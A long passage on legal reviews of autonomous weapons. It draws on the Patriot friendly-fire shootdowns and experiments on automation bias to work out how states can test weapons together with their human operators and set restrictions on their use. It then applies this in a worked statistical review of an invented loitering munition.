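During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two aircraft were among the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at in the campaign, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

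The crews had little to check the classification against. MIT Technology Review reports that the control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. Friendly aircraft were also supposed to answer a coded radio signal, but The Register (2004) reports that British investigators linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of this identification system. The investigators also found that the crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped it identify the aircraft as friendly. According to Hawley, the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide.

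The Army had warning of the problem before the war, because Patriot had misclassified aircraft and missiles in several tests. The developers did not fully fix it, and the Army did not cover it in crew training. Everyone assumed that the operators would compensate, but Hawley writes that this was "never verified empirically during testing". Training consisted largely of drills, and the culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on an automated system, and traces that bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

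The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That procedure suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which the board describes as more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Targets were again rare, so even a very low rate of two mistakes in 41,000 flights meant that two of only 11 engagements were mistakes. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted to fix the identification system, which it found had performed very poorly in exercises too.

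Putting people back in charge did not quickly solve the problem. The Army concluded that two people in a van could no longer do the job, so it later tested new Patriot software with a larger command team. Hawley reports that engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent in the test. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance.

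Researchers disagree about how much operator psychology is to blame for such accidents. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) instead attributes the Patriot shootdowns and the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. The two explanations overlap a good deal, because a badly designed screen can cause the over-reliance that investigators later find in the crew.

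The Iran Air case also shows the risk of simply teaching operators to distrust the machine. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Experiments on over-reliance and distrust

Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. In May 2025 they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. The cadets could judge by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail, and had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. After most answers, they received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could then change their answers. The comparison group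 was 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier nine-country survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) that used the same task.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. A weapons reviewer needs the rate for trials where the advice was wrong, which the researchers' statistical model estimates at 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

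The figures for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, need similar care. In each group, about 45 per cent of trials counted as rejections. But the 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, with AI advice on 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials. The published total is 516, so it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

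Even so, this is evidence that human review can help. The cadets deferred to wrong advice only about one time in twelve, and they still differed from the civilians after the researchers adjusted for each person's performance in practice rounds. It is less clear that military training explains the difference, since the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often (8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6) when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets became easier to persuade even though the advice was no better. A state's assurance to operators that a weapon has passed its legal review may have the same effect.

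Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic setting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study.

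The finding is encouraging, since it suggests that soldiers do not automatically approve what software recommends. But being reluctant to approve strikes is different from being able to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Someone who refused half of all strikes at random would be very cautious, but no more likely to stop a bad strike than a good one. It is also unclear whether removing the difference was an improvement, because explanations can lead people to trust a system they should not. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found simplistic or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

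Other results are less reassuring. In an experiment that the Houston Herald describes, people reversed their own identification of a target in about 58 per cent of the cases where an AI disagreed with it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* used realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and found that people may ignore an AI tool's data entirely. Accounts of real operations also conflict. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in the comments on Schneier's page, mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some of the AI's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of the system reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

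The results range from 8 to 58 per cent, so a reviewer cannot take a figure from the literature. The tasks, people and screens differed between studies, and those for the weapon under review will differ too.

### Testing the operator and the weapon together

The state has to measure how its own operators perform with its own weapon, a step the Army omitted with Patriot. The two most important figures are the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of false nominations that operators reject, and the wrongful rejection rate, *w*, which is the share of correct nominations that they reject. Testers need both, because an operator who rejects every nomination has a perfect catch rate but makes the weapon useless.

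The chance that an approved nomination is correct is then

$$\Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{s\pi(1-w)}{s\pi(1-w) + q(1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

which is the earlier formula with the rejected nominations taken out. On the road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the weapon made 9.5 correct nominations and 49.5 false ones for every 1,000 vehicles. Operators who catch 80 per cent of the false ones and wrongly reject 10 per cent of the others would approve about 8.6 correct nominations and 9.9 false ones. They would prevent about 40 false engagements, and more than half of the remaining attacks would still hit civilians. How high the catch rate has to be depends on the weapon and the place.

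A trial that measures these figures could run as follows:

1. Recruit ordinary crews and train them exactly as the army will train later ones. Engineers who know the weapon's weaknesses will catch too much.
2. Collect recordings in which the testers know what every vehicle was, and plant false nominations among the correct ones. Take them from mistakes that the weapon really made, with the scores that it gave.
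3. Give the crews their normal duties, including radio traffic, other drones to watch and the last hours of a night shift, and hold them to the time limit in the requirement.
4. Show the same recordings to other crews without the weapon's nominations, to find out whether the software makes people better or worse at the job.
5. Record every answer and how long it took.

The planted errors must also be about as rare as the weapon's real errors will be in service. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people over-rely on automation more when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets received wrong advice about half the time, and operators check more carefully when they expect frequent mistakes. The cadets' results may therefore be too optimistic for a weapon that is usually right.

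A realistic trial takes much longer. By the reasoning used for the weapon, catching all 59 planted errors would support a catch rate of 95 per cent. If one nomination in 50 is false, the crews have to judge 2,950 nominations to meet 59 false ones, which takes almost 100 shifts at 30 nominations a shift. The testers also need many different crews, since 59 answers from one very alert sergeant are little evidence of how anybody else would perform.

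A human's power to stop an attack needs a separate trial, in which the weapon attacks unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people fail to act when nothing prompts them, because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Testers should therefore include cases in which an ambulance drives into the area and the weapon raises no alarm.

Questionnaires take less effort than all this and usually produce favourable answers. Hawley found that testers of the later Patriot software wanted to assess the operators mainly that way. He objects that people who are new to a system "don't know what they don't know". He also warns that if a crew is poorly trained before a test, nobody can tell whether they failed because the job was too hard or because they hadn't been taught to do it properly.

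### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

A manufacturer may offer a shortcut. If the weapon wrongly nominates 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, and people shown the same images mistake 10 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, then surely both will be wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time. But the errors may not be independent, as with the crews who watch an area through smoke. The right calculation is

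$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = \Pr(\text{weapon wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{person wrong} \mid \text{weapon wrong})$$

and the last term may be far higher than 10 per cent.

Suppose that one image in ten is poor because of smoke or distance, and that both the weapon and the person do much worse on poor images. For simplicity, assume that among images of the same quality, the weapon's errors are independent of the person's.

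| Images | Share of all images | Weapon wrong | Person wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Poor | 10% | 41% | 55% | 22.55% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |

The weapon is still wrong about 5 per cent of civilian vehicles and the person about 10 per cent, but both are wrong about the same vehicle in 2.3 per cent of cases, almost five times the 0.5 per cent obtained by multiplying the two rates. The person therefore catches only 54 per cent of the weapon's mistakes, despite being right about 90 per cent of civilian vehicles. Testers who show the person randomly chosen images of civilian vehicles would report the 90 per cent figure, so they should measure the catch rate only on vehicles that the weapon has wrongly nominated.

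Automation bias makes matters worse, because a person who has seen the weapon's answer is more likely to repeat it. Some images also lack the information a person needs to check that answer. In the harder rounds of the West Point experiment, for example, one of the three features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias, which was reasonable for a study of psychology, but a weapon's sensors will still produce such images.

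More care from the operator would help little when smoke degrades the image. It is better to give the operator a second sensor that smoke does not affect in the same way, or to have the monitor block any nomination whose image falls below a minimum quality. The screen also needs a "cannot tell" button that blocks the attack. Without one, operators who are unsure have to guess, and the obvious guess is to accept the weapon's suggestion.

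### When the enemy jams the link or time is short

Approval needs time and usually a radio link, and an enemy will try to deny both. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that policy should therefore emphasise the judgement of the people who authorise force before deployment. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that involving a person in missile defence adds delay and makes the interceptor less likely to hit, although it also says operators serve an essential function.

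Speed is a good reason not to require approval for attacks on some targets. A missile that appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in 17 seconds if it flies at 900. A crew might approve one attack in that time but is unlikely to approve ten, so guns such as Phalanx have to rely on other limits. This reason does not apply to parked trucks. A drone that searches for trucks can usually circle for another minute while a person decides, and if the truck drives away in the meantime, the army loses only a chance to attack a truck that it may find again later.

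The pace of attacks varies even in missile defence. Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in a month, so its crews could perhaps have approved each launch on most days and kept the automatic mode for a mass attack. The reviewer would then have to approve both modes and specify who may switch between them. The automatic mode would need other restrictions to protect friendly and civilian aircraft, such as the safe corridors that the Defense Science Board proposed for aircraft returning from missions.

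Jamming is harder to answer. If the link fails, engineers can make the drone do one of three things:

- **Abandon the attack.** This is the safest choice for civilians, but it allows an enemy with a jammer to disarm the weapon.
- **Continue against the target that a person has already chosen.** In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators chose the targets on their screens and that the drones could continue if they lost the signal. This is reasonable for a bomber parked on a military airfield, which will still be a lawful target a minute later. It is much riskier for a truck that is approaching a village.
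- **Choose a new target.** The weapon is then autonomous again, in the conditions for which the state required approval. The 2012 version of the directive from the US Department of Defense ruled this out for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which had to be designed not to select and engage new targets after losing communications.

Militaries also have ways to keep the operator connected to the weapon. Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect, though a cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Moving the operator closer to the drone or relaying the signal through a second aircraft may also help.

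The War on the Rocks argument is convincing for a weapon that meets the required standard by itself, since a commander who knows the area and the targets can make the necessary judgements before launch. But a weapon that cannot reliably tell an army truck from a civilian one still cannot do so when jamming cuts it off from its operator. The state then has to make up for that weakness in another way, for example by letting the weapon attack only air-defence vehicles whenever the link is down, or keep the weapon away from places where the enemy is jamming.

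The reviewer should have testers cut the link to the drone at every stage of an attack, including between the officer's approval and the launch. The testers should also restore the link after a minute and check that the drone does not act on the old approval. If the weapon has an autonomous mode, they need to look for any setting that switches to that mode when the link fails, because a commander whose drones keep returning without firing will be tempted to use that setting.

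## Choosing and combining restrictions: a worked review

A reviewer who knows how to test an order, a monitor and an operator still has to choose among them. *Reviewing Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* (Tattersall and Copeland, 2021) describes three possible test results for software that attacks computers by itself, which could apply to any autonomous weapon. The weapon may meet the state's standard, meet it only with programming restrictions or human input, or fail unless engineers change it. Most of the difficult choices arise in the second case.

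### An order of questions

The reviewer can take each decision gap in turn and ask:

1. Can testers measure how often the weapon gets the decision wrong? If not, nobody can show that a restriction has reduced the errors enough, so the weapon must not have to make that decision at all.
2. Does the gap appear only in conditions that people can identify? If so, a use limit can rule them out.
3. Can the weapon detect those conditions? If so, engineers can build the limit in.
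4. Can a person make the decision better, with the information and time available? If so, the state can require human input.

If every answer is no, the state has to redesign the weapon or reject it.

On the first question, testers have sometimes stopped too early. A weapon that makes no mistakes in 200 trials could still have an error rate as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the state allows 1 per cent, the weapon has not failed, and another 99 trials without a mistake would show that it meets the limit at the same confidence level. Proportionality is harder to test because there are no agreed answers to measure against, but the reviewer may still be able to approve the weapon. Tattersall and Copeland suggest restricting a weapon to a narrow category of objects, or to attacks with little or no risk of civilian harm, so that it never has to weigh civilian harm against military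 advantage. Only the second restriction achieves this, because a weapon that attacks only missile launchers may still find one beside a block of flats.

In answering the second question, a reviewer may make the statistical mistake of sorting the results by light, distance, terrain and weather, then approving the weapon for whichever conditions produced no errors. A weapon that falls just short of the standard has about a 5 per cent chance of passing in any one condition. If it falls just short in 20 conditions, it will on average pass in one of them by luck. The reviewer should therefore choose the conditions before the trials, or run new trials in any conditions chosen from the results.

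Conditions can also change during an attack. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* warns that a sandstorm, a snowstorm or heavy wind can make a highly reliable system highly unreliable within an hour. A built-in limit has an advantage here if the weapon can measure visibility, because the weapon is in the storm while the commander may be 40 kilometres away.

For the fourth question, the reviewer has to compare the person with the weapon on the cases the weapon gets wrong. Someone who recognises launchers very well in daylight will not correct the errors caused by smoke if their only view is through the weapon's own camera.

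### What each restriction relies on and how it fails

| Restriction | What it relies on | What it costs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use limit | People who know the conditions and obey the order | Missions outside the limit, and the surveillance needed to check the conditions | One unit at a time, under pressure or through outdated information |
| Built-in limit | A sensor, clock or map that measures the right thing | Engineering, testing, and flexibility in an emergency | In every copy at once, if the requirement or the map is wrong |
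| Required human input | A person with independent information, enough time and usually a radio link | Speed, trained operators and video capacity | When the person repeats the weapon's mistake, or the enemy jams the link |

If more than one restriction would close the gap, it makes sense to limit the targets and the place first, because this can also reduce the civilian harm that the commander has to weigh. Engineers can then build in the parts of these limits that the weapon can measure. Operator decisions are best kept for what the limits don't cover, since an army has few trained operators and each can judge only a limited number of nominations well.

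This order will not suit every weapon. A ship's missile-defence gun leaves no time for approvals, while a weapon that searches a town for targets may need them whatever other limits it has. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argue against looking for one form of human control that fits every weapon. They think milder forms may be enough for some defensive weapons and for weapons that operate in very limited surroundings.

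Combining restrictions helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an order and a built-in boundary both keep a weapon out of villages. If the commander and the weapon both use last month's map, neither restriction will protect a camp that refugees set up last week. Checking live video would add much more protection than a second restriction based on the same map.

### An invented munition and its test results

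The rest of the review uses invented test results for an invented weapon, a loitering munition that searches for air-defence vehicles and destroys itself when it strikes one. The ICRC reports that nearly 24 states were producing loitering munitions by mid-2022, though not all of these weapons can select their own targets.

The state's policy allows at most 1 per cent of the munition's attacks to be false engagements, and testers have to show this at 95 per cent confidence. Tattersall and Copeland give an example of 98 to 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective, and the 1 per cent limit is at the strict end of that range.

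The testers chose three conditions in advance and counted how many of the munition's nominations were wrong:

| Conditions | Wrong nominations | Share wrong in the trials | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear open ground | 0 of 400 | 0% | 0.75% |
| Open ground in smoke | 6 of 200 | 3% | 5.8% |
| Built-up areas | 18 of 200 | 9% | 13.1% |

The upper bound is the highest true error rate that the results leave plausible. For *k* wrong nominations out of *n*, it is the value of *p* that solves

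$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true rate is *p*. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the earlier sample-size formula solved for the error rate.

The munition passes on clear open ground and fails in the other two conditions. It could easily have failed there too, because one wrong nomination in the 400 would have raised the first bound to 1.2 per cent, above the policy's limit of 1 per cent. Even a munition with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half that limit, would make no mistakes in 400 nominations only about 13 per cent of the time.

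The poor result in built-up areas is realistic. According to the German research institute GIGA (2026), autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan do not reliably tell civilians from combatants in crowded towns and cities.

Applying these bounds to real attacks requires several assumptions:

- The nominations in the trials were independent of each other.
- The munition attacks everything it nominates unless a restriction stops it.
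- Every attack takes place in one of the three conditions, and conditions in battle are no harder than in the matching trials.
- The area of use has the same mix of air-defence vehicles and other vehicles as the trials.

The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. If the area of use has ten times as many civilian vehicles per air-defence vehicle as the trials did, the bound for clear open ground rises from 0.75 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the munition fails the review even in its best conditions. Any approval must therefore include a use limit that keeps the munition away from civilian traffic.

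### Limiting the munition to clear open ground

The gap passes the first two questions, since the testers have measured it and it appears only in smoke and in built-up areas. Limiting use to clear open ground would leave a bound of 0.75 per cent, which meets the policy. That figure assumes that every attack takes place there.

Some will not. A crew may activate the munition too close to a town, or misjudge how far it will search. If a share *x* of its attacks takes place in built-up areas and the rest on clear open ground, the combined bound in per cent is

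$$0.75(1-x)+13.1x$$

If 5 per cent of attacks are in built-up areas, the bound is about 1.4 per cent and the munition fails. The bound reaches 1 per cent when about one attack in 49 is in a built-up area. To show by exercises alone that no more than 2 per cent of attacks stray, the state would need 149 consecutive exercises without a stray attack, far more than most armed forces would run for a single weapon.

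The third question leads to a solution, because the munition can compare a target's position with a map of built-up areas. Suppose engineers build in a boundary that blocks 99 per cent of attacks in those areas. Out of every 10,000 attempted attacks, 500 would be in built-up areas, and the boundary would let five of them through. The combined bound falls back to about 0.75 per cent, so the use limit and the boundary together pass, even though the use limit alone failed and crews are no more careful than before.

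The 99 per cent figure applies only to places on the map. If half of the stray attacks are in new or unmapped settlements, the boundary stops only about half of all stray attacks, the bound rises to about 1.1 per cent, and the munition fails again. So the commander still needs recent pictures of the area, and the testers should include unmapped settlements when they measure how well the boundary works.

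Smoke is less dangerous but moves. If no attacks stray into built-up areas, the bound stays within 1 per cent as long as no more than about 5 per cent of attacks take place in smoke. The munition could also measure visibility and block an attack when visibility is worse than in the clear-ground trials. Testers would need to check that the sensor detects smoke around the target, which may be several kilometres from the munition.

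### How good an operator would have to be

The army may object that smoke is common near air-defence vehicles under attack, and that it needs the munition there. The fourth question is whether a person could reduce false engagements to 1 per cent.

Take the upper bound for smoke and assume that operators approve every correct nomination. Out of 1,000 nominations, about 942 are correct and 58 are wrong. If at most 1 per cent of attacks may be wrong, 942 correct attacks leave room for about 9.5 wrong ones, so the operators have to reject the other 49 or so. In general, if *f* is the share of nominations that are wrong and *L* is the share of attacks that may be, the catch rate *c* has to satisfy

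$$c\geq 1-\frac{L(1-f)}{f(1-L)}$$

The table rounds the required catch rates up to the next whole per cent.

| Conditions | Wrong per 1,000 nominations | Wrong attacks that may remain | Catch rate needed | Planted errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 58 | 9.5 | 84% | 18 |
| Built-up areas | 131 | 8.8 | 94% | 49 |

Operators also reject some correct nominations, which makes the remaining mistakes a larger share of the attacks. If they rejected 10 per cent of the correct nominations, they would have to catch about 85 per cent of the wrong nominations in smoke.

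The numbers of planted errors are slightly too low because they were calculated as if the weapon's bound were certain. Each test has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing something it should have failed, so the chance that at least one of the two wrongly passes something may be close to 10 per cent. The reviewer can correct for this by allowing 2.5 per cent for each test. The operators then have to catch 86 per cent of planted errors in smoke and still 94 per cent in built-up areas, and the testers need to plant 25 errors in smoke and 60 in built-up areas. The same correction raises the bound for the use limit with the built-in boundary from 0.75 to about 0.92 per cent, which still passes if the figures of 5 and 99 per cent are right.

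The testers need 25 errors, but the munition made only six real mistakes in smoke. Showing the same six to several crews would not give 25 independent results, because an image that fools one crew will probably fool the next. At an error rate of 3 per cent, the testers would have to record about 830 nominations in smoke to collect 25 different mistakes. They could collect them sooner by staging harder scenes, but they would then be testing the crews on errors that the munition may never make.

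A single policy for all conditions may also be too lenient in towns. The Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021) expects states to set a stricter standard for telling lawful from unlawful targets in a complex urban area than in a remote, uninhabited one. If the state allowed only 0.5 per cent in built-up areas, the operators would have to catch 97 per cent of the wrong nominations. Even without the correction for two tests, they would have to catch all of 99 planted errors to show that they could do this.

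Published results on how often people accept wrong advice vary too widely to show whether crews could reach any of these rates. Requiring operator input is at least worth a trial in smoke, particularly if operators have a heat-sensing camera that works better there than the munition's own sensor. In a town, even an operator who caught every misidentified vehicle would still have the harder task of judging who is behind the walls near the target.

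### What a pass leaves undecided

The 1 per cent limit covers attacks on wrong targets, but does not account for how many civilians an attack harms. A false engagement that destroys an empty lorry counts the same as one that destroys a full bus. A correct hit on an air-defence vehicle in a hospital car park counts as a success in the trials, though the attack may be plainly disproportionate.

The limit also does not account for how often the army uses the munition. If the true error rate were 0.75 per cent, 100 attacks would carry about an even chance of at least one false engagement. Whether that risk is acceptable depends partly on what the attacks achieve. Destroying air defences that prevent the evacuation of a besieged town brings a different military advantage from destroying a few spare launchers in the last week of a war.

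Meeting the limit does not satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions either. If waiting ten minutes for a surveillance drone to confirm the target has no disadvantage, the commander should wait, even though the munition has passed its review. The commander should also use a different weapon if one is available that would achieve the same result with less risk to civilians.

The figure is still useful, because a commander who knows the error rate in each condition can estimate the risk to civilians much better than one who knows only that the state has approved the munition. The figure is one input to the legal judgement, and the commander has to get the others from the mission.

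### When to refuse

An approval is useful only if it leaves a use that the army needs and can carry out within the limits. Suppose the army's plans show that it expects nearly all enemy launchers to be in towns. An approval for open ground would then cover fighting that the army does not expect to do. Use in towns would be part of the munition's normal or expected use, so the reviewer would have to assess it. If no restriction makes the munition lawful there, the reviewer should refuse approval.

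The state should also refuse a mode of use when approval would depend on people or equipment the state doesn't have. A rule that an operator must approve each attack is of little use if the army has six trained operators for 200 munitions. The reviewer could approve the mode for as many munitions as those operators can handle, but should not approve it for the rest on a promise to train more operators.

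A weapon that is refused approval is often redesigned. Tattersall and Copeland describe a loop of tests in which a weapon that fails is reprogrammed or retrained, and they note that modifications will often improve a weapon's compliance with the law. But new recognition software can make new mistakes, so the 400 clean nominations on open ground would no longer count. A manufacturer that retrains the munition to cope with smoke therefore risks losing its existing approval, which gives it a reason to prefer restrictions to improvements. The state could weaken that incentive by keeping the old version approved until the new one passes.

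A refusal can also harm civilians. An air-defence vehicle in a town may be a lawful target, and an army that cannot use the munition there may shell the vehicle instead, which would do more harm to the people nearby. This is a serious argument against a blanket refusal, but a weaker one against refusing only attacks on targets that the munition finds by itself. If a person has identified the vehicle from other evidence and aims the munition at it, the attack does not depend on the software that failed the trials. The state can review that mode separately, much as it would review any other guided weapon.

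### The resulting approval

For the invented munition, the approval could read as follows:

1. The munition may attack only the listed types of air-defence vehicle, and only with the software version that passed the trials.
2. It may select its own targets only on clear open ground, in visibility no worse than in the trials. Live video must show no civilians and no standing buildings in the area or in the safety belt around it.
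3. The built-in boundary and the visibility check must be working. Crews may not switch them off, and must compare the map with pictures taken that day.
4. Before each activation, the commander must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether a safer method would achieve the same advantage. If the facts change, the commander must call off the attack where that is still possible.
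5. The state refuses all use in smoke for now. It will consider allowing attacks there with an operator's approval if ordinary crews catch at least 25 different planted errors without missing one, under realistic conditions.
6. The state refuses all attacks in built-up areas on targets that the munition has selected, even with an operator's approval. A person may not aim it at a target there until a separate review has approved that mode.
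7. The state refuses any use against people or against types of vehicle that are not on the list.

The commander should receive the failed test results along with this text. Massingham and McKenzie, in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, expect a review to produce information on a weapon's failure rate, its predictability and the data used to train it. They want armed forces to record who receives this information, because that record would help a court establish what the user knew.

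The refusals matter because criminal law may not cover every commander who ignores the test results. The Lieber Institute's article discusses whether commanders could be guilty of wilful killing for deploying a weapon where they know it cannot recognise civilians. Massingham and McKenzie explain that the International Criminal Court generally requires intent, or knowledge that the result was "virtually certain", and does not punish recklessness. A commander who sent the munition into a town knowing that up to 13 per cent of its nominations there might be wrong could argue that no particular civilian death was virtually certain. If the refusal is a written order, the state can discipline the commander for disobeying it, whether or not anyone dies.

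## Writing the approval and keeping its restrictions in force

The seven conditions on the invented munition have no effect until someone with authority puts them into orders, training and software. A weapons review only produces legal advice. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that whoever decides whether to buy or field a weapon also gets technical, operational and policy advice. They think a finding that the weapon's normal or expected use is unlawful should overrule this other advice. If the finding is "lawful under certain conditions", the decision-maker may weigh the other advice too.

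An official may reject the munition as too expensive, but may not field it without the reviewer's conditions, because the reviewer never found the unrestricted munition lawful. The simplest safeguard is to copy the conditions into the order that authorises fielding, and to have the authorisation lapse if the army stops meeting them.

### The contents of an approval

| Part of the approval | Entry for the munition | Who has to act on it |
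|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Software version, sensors, warhead, map format, target profiles and the modes that crews may select | Engineers, who block every other version |
| Permitted uses | Listed air-defence vehicles, on clear open ground, in visibility no worse than in the trials | Operations staff, who copy the wording into orders and planning checklists |
| Evidence | No wrong nominations in 400, with the places, dates, weather and mix of traffic | The test agency, which keeps the recordings |
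| Known failures | The results in smoke and in built-up areas | The training school, which teaches them to every crew |
| Review triggers | Changes to the weapon, the enemy or the area of use | Manufacturer, intelligence staff and units, who must report them |

Each entry needs to name the post responsible and a deadline. If the approval states only that "the army" will train crews, no particular person is responsible for the training and there is no date by which it must be done.

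Engineers can identify the approved software by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one character in the file almost certainly changes the hash, so the launcher can block any version whose hash is not on the approved list. The configuration also has to include the mode, because an approval that named only the weapon would cover all its modes.

The evidence belongs in the approval because it shows when the approval stops being valid. The munition's bound of 0.75 per cent is based on the mix of vehicles in the trials. Even if every attack takes place on clear open ground, the bound reaches 1 per cent once there are about a third more civilian vehicles per air-defence vehicle than in the trials. A commander given only the words "approved for open ground" would not know to watch for that increase.

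### Whether a reviewer can bind later attacks

The lawyer who approves a weapon does not command the unit that later fires it. Commanders and users are responsible for actual attacks, as Copeland says of the traditional review, so one could object that conditions on use either intrude on the commander's job or have no binding force.

The first half of the objection is weak. The review determines what the state may give its commanders and with which instructions, but it does not decide on any attack. Armies routinely give commanders equipment with limits that the commanders may not exceed. The boundary between the review and the advice of the lawyer who accompanies the unit remains unclear. Experts who met in Sydney in 2023 listed this among the main unsolved problems, because the weapon or its surroundings may change during deployment. A workable division would let the unit's lawyer tighten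 the review's conditions at any time, but never loosen them, and require the lawyer to report when the conditions no longer fit the facts.

The second half is stronger, because armed forces do not always follow their own rules. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. Officials said the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition. General guidelines are easier to neglect than a condition in a fielding order, but largely the same organisations would have to carry out both.

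### What states have made public

States seldom publish their reviews, but some have described how they carry them out. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three checks that a new weapon can face in the United States. Lawyers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, and testers establish what it can do. If the weapon is autonomous, senior officials also decide whether it satisfies Pentagon policy, once before development and again before fielding.

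Under a Pentagon directive, legal review covers modified weapons as well as new ones. The military lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, who summarise the directive in a Lieber Institute article on the tactical edge, say that the reviewing attorney also assesses restrictions on use and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. Under an Army regulation, if soldiers change a fielded weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office must review the weapon again.

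The policy check comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the directive requires tests against adaptive enemies who use realistic countermeasures. Operators must also be able to easily understand the weapon's controls.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. The deadline fell in September 2026, and Wood and Hamilton still treated the existing directive as current on 23 September.

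According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A later law adds provisions on legal reviews to that report, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AI-law database AGORA.

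Australia's revised guide is an internal document, but Copeland has described its structure. One part covers definitions and responsibilities, another the traditional steps, and a third the functional review. According to the timetable he gave, the trial of the functional review was due to end by March 2026. He also proposes extending reviews across a weapon's life. Lawyers would first tell the designers what the law requires, then decide whether the weapon is lawful, and then monitor it in service.

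British guidance from 2016 and the ICRC's 2006 guide both treat a modified weapon as new if the modification matters legally.

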